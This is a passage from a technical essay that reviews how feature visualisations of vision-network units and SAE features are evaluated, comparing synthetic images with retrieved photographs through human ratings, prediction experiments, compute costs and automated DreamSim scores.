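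In 2023, Fel and colleagues left every method with a learned image prior out of their benchmark, because such methods keep their pictures close to natural images and would inevitably score well on realism. For the same reason, EnergyDPS was almost certain to beat MACO on QualiCLIP. Its lead over DiffExplainer is more informative, since both use diffusion models.

The two scores also disagree with each other. QualiCLIP ranks DiffExplainer last, while NRQM ranks it level with EnergyDPS, even though human raters scored its pictures about a point lower. MACO's NRQM score is 8.16 on feature 9863 and 3.76 on feature 4831. Most of what follows from the DINOv3 study therefore relies on the human ratings.

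### Four people and two language models

The raters saw four images from one method in a two-by-two grid, without the method's name or the feature number. They described the shared concept in a few words and scored how visible it was. A score of 1 meant they could not really see a shared concept, and a score of 4 meant it was very clear.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
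| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |

All four people and both language models gave EnergyDPS their highest average, which is the best evidence in its favour. Its lead over MACO depends heavily on the third rater, who gave MACO almost all ones, while the other three rated the two methods much closer together. That lead averages 0.86 points across all four people, but 0.30 without the third rater. EnergyDPS's lead over DiffExplainer is more robust, at 0.46 points or more for every rater.

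The simple averages of these columns are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, whereas the paper gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92 as its main result. The differences are small, but they reverse the order of MACO and DiffExplainer. With four raters who disagree this much, the scores are not enough to rank those two methods.

Hiding the methods' names may not have kept the raters blind for long. Each method has a recognisable look, which a rater scoring 100 grids from each will soon notice. The third rater's 1.02 for MACO could be a reaction to its style, regardless of the feature shown.

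The shuffling argument also applies to the ratings, because a rater who sees only the grid can judge whether four pictures share a concept, but not whether the feature responds to that concept. Four clear pictures of lawns would get a high score even if the feature responds to mower handles. Zhou and colleagues also measured how similar the raters' descriptions were, and EnergyDPS had the lowest variance (0.251, against 0.264 for DiffExplainer and 0.292 for MACO). This measure has the same limitation, because raters would all describe the lawns in the example and their agreement would not show that the feature responds to something else.

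The study's most serious gap is that nobody rated the retrieved photographs, so it compares only three ways to make synthetic images. The four top photographs were natural images and already had the target activation, because they defined it. A rating of 3.5 for them would have supported retrieval, while a rating of 2 would have shown that generated images can make a feature's meaning clearer than the best real examples do.

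It is also unclear whether the MACO scores come from the published method. The appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes a method that adjusts pixels directly for 1,000 steps. The published method keeps an image's frequency magnitudes fixed and adjusts only the phases. The description may be careless and the code correct. But Zhou and colleagues complain of high-frequency artefacts in the MACO images, which fixed magnitudes are meant to limit. If they did optimise pixels, the comparison is with an older and weaker kind of activation maximisation.

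Choosing between neurons and SAE features seems to matter almost as much as choosing a visualisation method. In the test described earlier, GPT-5.4 rated SAE features 0.66 points higher than neurons. In the main study, it rated EnergyDPS 0.81 points higher than MACO and 0.76 higher than DiffExplainer. Someone whose pictures of a neuron are confusing might therefore gain about as much by training a sparse autoencoder as by switching to a better generator.

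### What the pictures cost

Zhou and colleagues timed each method on one Nvidia H100 processor.

| Method | Seconds per sample | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Search through all of ImageNet | 4,252 | 3.8 GiB |
| MACO | 48 | 7.6 GiB |
| DiffExplainer | 217 | 25.9 GiB |
| EnergyDPS | 96 | 14.2 GiB |

A "sample" is the wrong unit for judging retrieval, though they use it to call the method prohibitively compute-intensive. One pass serves every feature in the layer, so a researcher spends the 4,252 seconds (71 minutes) only once. In that time EnergyDPS makes 44 images, enough for 11 features at four images each. At the same number of images per feature, it would need almost 11 hours for the study's 100 features and 44 days for a dictionary of 10,000.

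For a single feature, EnergyDPS is much quicker than a full scan. But the scan is hard to avoid entirely, because Zhou and colleagues used the top four photographs to decide how strongly the generated images should activate each feature. DiffExplainer's figure may also be too high for larger sets of images, since it can reuse a prompt with new starting noise.

### A test that the wrong pictures would fail

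Shuffled pictures would not help someone predict how a feature responds to new images. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction with a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of a person. They gave it evidence about an SAE feature and two natural images it had not seen, and asked which image activates the feature more. The two images were similar overall but differed strongly in how much they activated the feature. The study used two general-purpose vision networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, each with ImageNet and three datasets of birds and cars. Each of the eight combinations had 1,000 features, with five pairs of images per feature.

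Their synthetic images are edited versions of real ones. The network represents each patch of a photograph as a list of numbers $h$, and an SAE feature has a direction $w$ and an activation $z$ there. Gu and colleagues change the activation by a factor $\gamma$:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,w$$

A decoder trained to rebuild images from such lists then turns the result into a picture. Values of $\gamma$ above 1 strengthen the feature, and values below 1 weaken it. The top photographs for one bird feature suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have responded to the pose of the tail or to birds in flight. In the edited pictures, the tail turned whiter as the feature grew stronger, which was evidence that the feature responded to the colour.

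The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would give 50%. The last column averages all eight combinations.

| Evidence given to the language model | DINOv3, North American birds | DINOv3, ImageNet | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8 | 74.1 | 63.6 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Top images and edited images | 68.2 | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
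| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 76.2 | 72.7 |

Real images that hardly activate the feature improved the predictions by about five points on average, and edited images by about one. For DINOv3 on ImageNet, the setting most like that of Zhou and colleagues, the edited images made the predictions worse. They helped more on birds and cars, where the features are subtler and two of them often respond to the same part of a picture. Adding edited images to the other two kinds helped in seven of the eight combinations, so Gu and colleagues' description of them as complementary to the real ones is fair. But for a researcher with time to add only one kind to the top images, the low-activation images are the better choice, and they can be collected in the same scan of the dataset.

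The edited images cannot stand in for EnergyDPS or MACO images in this test, because they were not optimised or sampled to reach a chosen activation. When they were run back through the network, the feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. Some of the evidence given to the language model was therefore misleading, and a more reliable way of making synthetic images might have helped it more. Repeating the test with EnergyDPS images at matched activation would measure their value far better than QualiCLIP or NRQM does.

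### Optimising features inside Stable Diffusion

Szokalski and Modrzejewski make the strongest recent case for optimisation. They studied features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images instead of recognising them. They used a version fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles, with an existing sparse autoencoder for one of its layers.

A diffusion model processes an image at many levels of noise, and a feature may be active at only some of them. Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation, works as follows:

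1. Run the model on its training images and find up to three noise levels at which the feature is most often among the 20 most active.
2. Generate a starting image while adding the feature's direction to the layer's activations, a technique known as steering.
3. Keep that image in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with, called a latent.
4. Optionally add fresh noise to match the chosen noise level, run the latent through the model and measure the feature's activation.
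5. Change the latent along the gradient to raise the activation, and repeat from step 4 for 100 steps.
6. Decode the latent into a picture.

Optimising the latent is about ten times faster than optimising pixels, and it keeps the decoder's checkerboard patterns out of the gradient. It also introduces a new problem, because the decoder produces overexposed images from latent values that were rare in its training. Two extra penalties, used alongside the usual small shifts, rotations and changes of scale, keep the values in their normal range.

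For feature 9984, the method produced delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every noise level tested and from different random starts. The dataset images that activate the feature had no object or texture in common, but the diagonal is visible in their composition once one knows about it. Szokalski and Modrzejewski are slightly inconsistent here, writing in their results section that the dataset images clearly share the diagonal and in their conclusion that no shared concept is legible in them. The reasonable reading is that the optimised images made an easily overlooked pattern obvious.

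Optimisation should be good at showing a feature like a diagonal arrangement, which can occur in a picture of anything. The retrieved images have only the arrangement in common, and the viewer has to find it. The optimised images leave the subjects out. Such a feature would be hard to describe in a text prompt, and a sampler that fills its images with realistic objects might hide it again.

The diagonal could have come from the starting image, which the researchers made by steering the same feature. That seems unlikely, because the steered images for feature 9984 had no consistent diagonal structure. Still, every search without a starting image collapsed into noise, so the method can only find patterns it can reach from a suitable one.

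The evidence comes entirely from looking at the pictures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose their settings by eye on some of the first 30 features and channels, and the results could change with those settings. The picture for feature 14 looked like a muddy crowd until stronger transformations turned it into cables, which the researchers preferred partly because the feature's dataset images also show cables. This is a sensible way to choose a setting, but it means the match with the dataset is no longer independent evidence. Their two main examples, features 9984 and 10331, are not among the first 30, but a few good examples do not show how often the method works. Feature 10331 gave clear human figures at two noise levels and nearly blank pictures at the third.

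The synthetic images also produce much higher activations than real images do. Feature 9984 reached 10.6 at one noise level and between 7 and 8 at the others, while its usual maximum is 3 to 4. High activation alone evidently does not make a picture clear, because two ordinary channels of the same layer reached 14.3 and 11.7, also well above their normal range, and gave mixtures of animal parts or noise. Stopping the search for feature 9984 at an activation of 3 or 4 would show whether the strokes still appear at that level. A simpler test, which needs no synthetic images, is to mirror the dataset images from left to right. This reverses every diagonal but keeps the subjects the same, so if the feature responds to that diagonal, its activation should fall.

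## What people can predict from each kind of image

Someone who has learned from a visualisation what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to new images. In a prediction test, researchers show people a visualisation and two new images, and ask which one activates the unit more. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

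$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

People can sometimes guess well from the two images alone, so their accuracy without a visualisation is not always 50%. If it is already 80%, reaching 85% with a visualisation is a small gain.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran the first test of this kind for units in the middle of a network. On one side of a screen, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1, and on the other side nine that activate it very little. Between them were two photographs from ImageNet's validation set, one from near the top of the channel's ranking and one from the bottom. Participants chose the photograph they thought activated the channel strongly, rated their confidence and then learned the answer. The references were photographs in one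 condition and synthetic images made with the Fourier method in another, and a third condition had no references.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs as references, 82 ± 4% with synthetic images, and about half the time with no references. (The margins here and below are two standard errors.) When they were right, they were more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

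A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 other channels, varied the number of references.

| References | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |

The experiment in the second row used the same layout as the first. Accuracy with photographs was nearly the same in both, but accuracy with synthetic images was ten points lower in the second, so the better-known figure of 82% may be too high. Thirteen of the 23 people had no expertise in neural networks, and they did about as well as the experts.

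Published visualisations are often hand-picked, so Borowski and colleagues also compared channels chosen for their clear pictures with randomly chosen ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant. For both kinds of channel, they predicted better from photographs than from synthetic images.

Weakly activating reference images seem to help too. Three participants said these images were important in their decisions. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that a language model predicted activations better when it was also given images that barely activate the feature.

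### Whether photographs have an unfair advantage

Reference photographs resemble the test photographs, so a participant could match one mower on a lawn with another and answer correctly without realising that the unit responds only to the handle. Matching is harder with a synthetic image, which looks like neither test photograph.

Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images, so the test should use them. They add that supporters of synthetic images see it as a strength that these images aren't limited to the natural distribution, because this supposedly lets them show more precisely what a unit responds to. That supposed precision did not make people better at predicting responses to photographs.

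If the goal is to predict how a unit will respond to more photographs from the same source, any resemblance between the reference and test photographs that makes predictions more accurate is a real benefit. But the test photographs came from the same dataset as the references and from nearly the same part of the ranking, since the strongly activating ones ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000. If a unit responds to stripes but its top photographs show baseballs, they will help someone predict its response to another baseball but will be little help with a striped shirt. Testing with photographs from a second, quite different dataset would show how much of the advantage remains.

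Participants were probably not just matching classes, because in a later experiment on 18 of the same channels, Zimmermann and colleagues found that few of the reference photographs had the same ImageNet label as the test photograph. The photographs could still have shared a colour or a background.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

That later experiment, from 2021, tested the claim that synthetic images show what causes a unit to respond. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Because both copies showed the same scene, participants could not find the answer by matching the scene as a whole.

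Of the study's 323 crowd workers, 50 took part in each of five conditions. Two of the researchers also took the whole test to estimate how well an expert could do.

| References | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Nine photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for one important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
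| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

All four kinds of reference raised the crowd workers' accuracy by six or seven percentage points. In the two-photograph task, accuracy was about 32 points above chance with synthetic images and 42 with photographs. Combining synthetic images with photographs, as researchers often do, gave no further benefit, and neither did blurring everything except the relevant part.

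Rules that use no information about the unit did nearly as well as people with visualisations. Choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy in which it covers the plainer area, such as blue sky. A model that predicts where people look was right 61% of the time. Only the rule of keeping the centre of the photograph visible failed, at 49%.

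Photographs no longer beat synthetic images among crowd workers once both options showed the same scene, which suggests that part of their advantage in the earlier experiment came from overall resemblance. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task online and photographs won again, so the laboratory setting did not cause the advantage. Synthetic images should have beaten photographs in the same-scene task if they isolate the cause of the activation in a way that people can use, but they did not.

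With margins of three or four points, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size between two kinds of reference. The square is also large, covering 16% of the photograph. To find out whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face, one would have to cover the eye and leave the face visible, but a square of this size would often hide much of both. Supporters of synthetic images expect them to reveal exactly this kind of distinction. The researchers acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit the test's precision.

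Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed less with one another than those who saw photographs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is none), was 0.14 between people who saw synthetic images and 0.33 between people who saw photographs. Both groups were equally accurate, so people seem to have drawn more varied conclusions from the synthetic images.

Accuracy depended much more on the unit than on the kind of reference image. People did very well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, and worse than chance on another whose images had no obvious theme. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

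### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Researchers also developed the Fourier method for InceptionV1, so synthetic images might do worse on other networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They chose 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit. About 76,000 responses passed their quality checks.

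With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer or larger networks was easier to predict than InceptionV1. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in all seven networks where both were tested. The researchers did not test synthetic images on the two vision transformers, because the only method that gave readable pictures for them added so much noise that it amounted to a random search.

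The settings of the Fourier method do not transfer well between networks, so the researchers adjusted two of them for each unit. They optimised until progress stalled, and they rewarded differences between the images as strongly as possible while keeping each image's activation at least as high as that of any photograph. This should also have kept many activations closer to the photographs' range than in the first experiment, where the synthetic images usually activated the channels about ten times as strongly as photographs did. The synthetic images still helped people less than photographs did, so their extreme activations are probably not the main reason.

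One of the nine networks was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its synthetic images helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. This measurement supports what Engstrom and colleagues had shown with pictures. Photographs still helped far more than synthetic images for both networks.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. In the easy version, the strongly activating test photograph came from roughly the 200 highest-ranked photographs. In the harder versions, it came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, while the references stayed the same. At the 99th percentile, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and dropped sharply with photographs. The researchers did not test synthetic images at the 95th percentile because accuracy with them was already fairly low in the easy version.

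Zimmermann and colleagues call this a small change, but ImageNet's training set has more than a million photographs, so over 10,000 of them rank above the 99th percentile, and the harder test photographs are much less extreme than the references. The researchers argue that the comparison is fair because the activations have a single smooth peak, which suggests that a unit responds to the same thing at both levels. A smooth distribution does not guarantee this. For example, one ResNet-50 neuron responds to snow at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Whether units respond to something different at lower activations or to fainter versions of the same pattern, people who had seen only the most extreme photographs could predict little about the less extreme ones.

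This result is a practical counterpart to the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues. The study did not include references from the middle of the ranking, and including them might have prevented some of the drop.

### An automated version of the test

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) estimated that testing people on the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They therefore used DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people, instead of human participants.

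Call the strongly and weakly activating test photographs $q_+$ and $q_-$, and the two sets of references $E_+$ and $E_-$. The method works as follows:

1. Use DreamSim to find the average similarity $s(q, E)$ of each test photograph to each set of references.
2. Work out how much more each test photograph resembles the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E_+) - s(q, E_-)$$

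3. Convert the difference between the two photographs into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q_+) - \Delta(q_-)]\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

4. Average $p$ over 20 pairs of test photographs. The result is the unit's machine interpretability score.

The researchers set $\alpha$, the only adjustable number, using human results for 5% of the units. They give its value as 0.16, but the formula could then never produce a score above 0.66, because similarities lie between −1 and 1. They report scores of 0.99, so their software probably divides by 0.16. Suppose the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.2 to the weak ones, a difference of 0.3, while the weak photograph has similarities of 0.25 and 0.35, a difference of −0.1. The two differences are 0.4 apart. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5, which corresponds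 to a 92% probability of a correct choice.

The scores correlate strongly with human accuracy. With photographs as references, the correlation is 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Human accuracy for a single unit is estimated from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect score would reach a correlation of about 0.82.

The researchers also used the scores to predict human accuracy before collecting new answers. For InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then tested 236 people on them. The scores averaged 0.99 for the high-scoring units and about 0.6 for the low-scoring ones, and human accuracy was close to the average in both groups.

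This success is also a reason for caution about the two-photograph task. DreamSim only compares how images look and has no information about the unit, yet it predicts almost all of the measurable variation in how well people do. People may reason differently and still find the same units easy. But the result shows that someone can do well on this task without finding what causes the activation, which was the concern about using photographs as references.

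Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1 scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. They also followed a ResNet-50 through its training. Its average score was above chance before training, when its units responded largely to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. A high score therefore means that a unit is easy to predict, as simple colour detectors are, but it doesn't show that the unit is important to the network.

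### Tests of newer synthetic images

All of these experiments used the Fourier method for their synthetic images. Its 2023 successor, MACO, did better in a covered-photograph test on class outputs. Fel and colleagues found that people who saw MACO images had about twice the odds of answering correctly as people who saw no visualisations, or about two and a half times the odds without the transparent areas. For example, if people with no visualisations were right 60% of the time, people who saw MACO images would be right about 75% of the time, or about 79% without the transparent areas.

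The study did not test photographs as references, so its results don't establish whether MACO has caught up with retrieval. It also did not test the class name alone, which might have helped people just as much. Its 19 class outputs included peacock, broccoli and computer mouse, and someone who recognises broccoli in the visualisation will choose the copy in which the broccoli is visible. MACO's advantage shows that its images make the class recognisable, but not necessarily that they reveal which parts of broccoli the network uses.

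A pilot for this study also shows how much the choice of test images matters. Fel and colleagues first placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment, and people who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time. The square that lowered the activation less often covered only background, which made the answer obvious. In the main study, they placed that square over another object or another part of the same object. Easy pairs may also partly explain why every method in VITAL's user study scored above 90% on class outputs.

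Apparently no published study has tested how well people can predict a hidden unit's response to new photographs from images made with diffusion models. The closest evidence is Gu and colleagues' test, in which a language model made the predictions and the synthetic images were edited photographs. So it is unknown whether images from EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer or DiG-IN would help people more than the top photographs do.

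The automated score would be an easy way to start. Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to images from the Fourier method without retuning, and its correlation with human accuracy across networks was 0.95. However, the score uses DreamSim, which compares the whole appearance of two images, so it would probably favour any method whose images look like photographs. For example, if a diffusion model adds a lawn to a picture of a mower handle, the lawn would raise the score whenever the test photograph also has one. A covered-photograph test with people would be more informative if it used smaller patches and included a condition with photographs.

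### Clear pictures and correct predictions

Ratings of clarity, such as those for the DINOv3 features, measure something different from prediction accuracy, because a rater cannot give a wrong answer.

How intuitive people find the images and how well they predict from them can differ in either direction. Borowski and colleagues asked participants to rate, from −100 to 100, how intuitive they found the synthetic images as an explanation of the top photographs for three channels known for their clear visualisations. The ratings varied widely from person to person and averaged close to zero. Yet in the main task, participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images. Some described the images as exhausting to understand, and four said that their first instinct was more reliable. The researchers say they were often surprised when participants found the correct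 photograph.

A clear picture can also mislead viewers about what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to anything red, but its visualisation shows four ripe strawberries. A viewer who concluded that the unit detects strawberries would correctly predict a stronger response to a ripe strawberry than to grey pavement, but would wrongly predict a stronger response to an unripe strawberry than to a red car. Prediction tests reveal this mistake only if they include pairs like the second one. The pairs in most of these experiments are more like the first, because the weaker photograph comes from the very bottom of the ranking.

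Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be a real case of such a gap. Zhou and colleagues' automated rater scored concepts as much clearer in images for SAE features than in images for neurons. In an exploratory comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in their automated score between a network's original units and features from two kinds of SAE. The two studies used different networks and SAEs, and one rated generated images while the other used photographs, so they do not contradict each other. Clearer concepts may also make little difference when the choice is between two extreme photographs, but matter more when the photographs are similar.

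One experiment could measure both clarity and prediction. Each person would rate how clear a set of images is, then use it to predict which photograph in each of several pairs activates the unit more, including some hard pairs. If people also predicted best for the units with the clearest images, researchers could use ratings as an easier substitute for prediction tests. Zhou and colleagues' raters looked at 100 grids of images per method, so adding a few of these choices to each grid would have been enough to test this.
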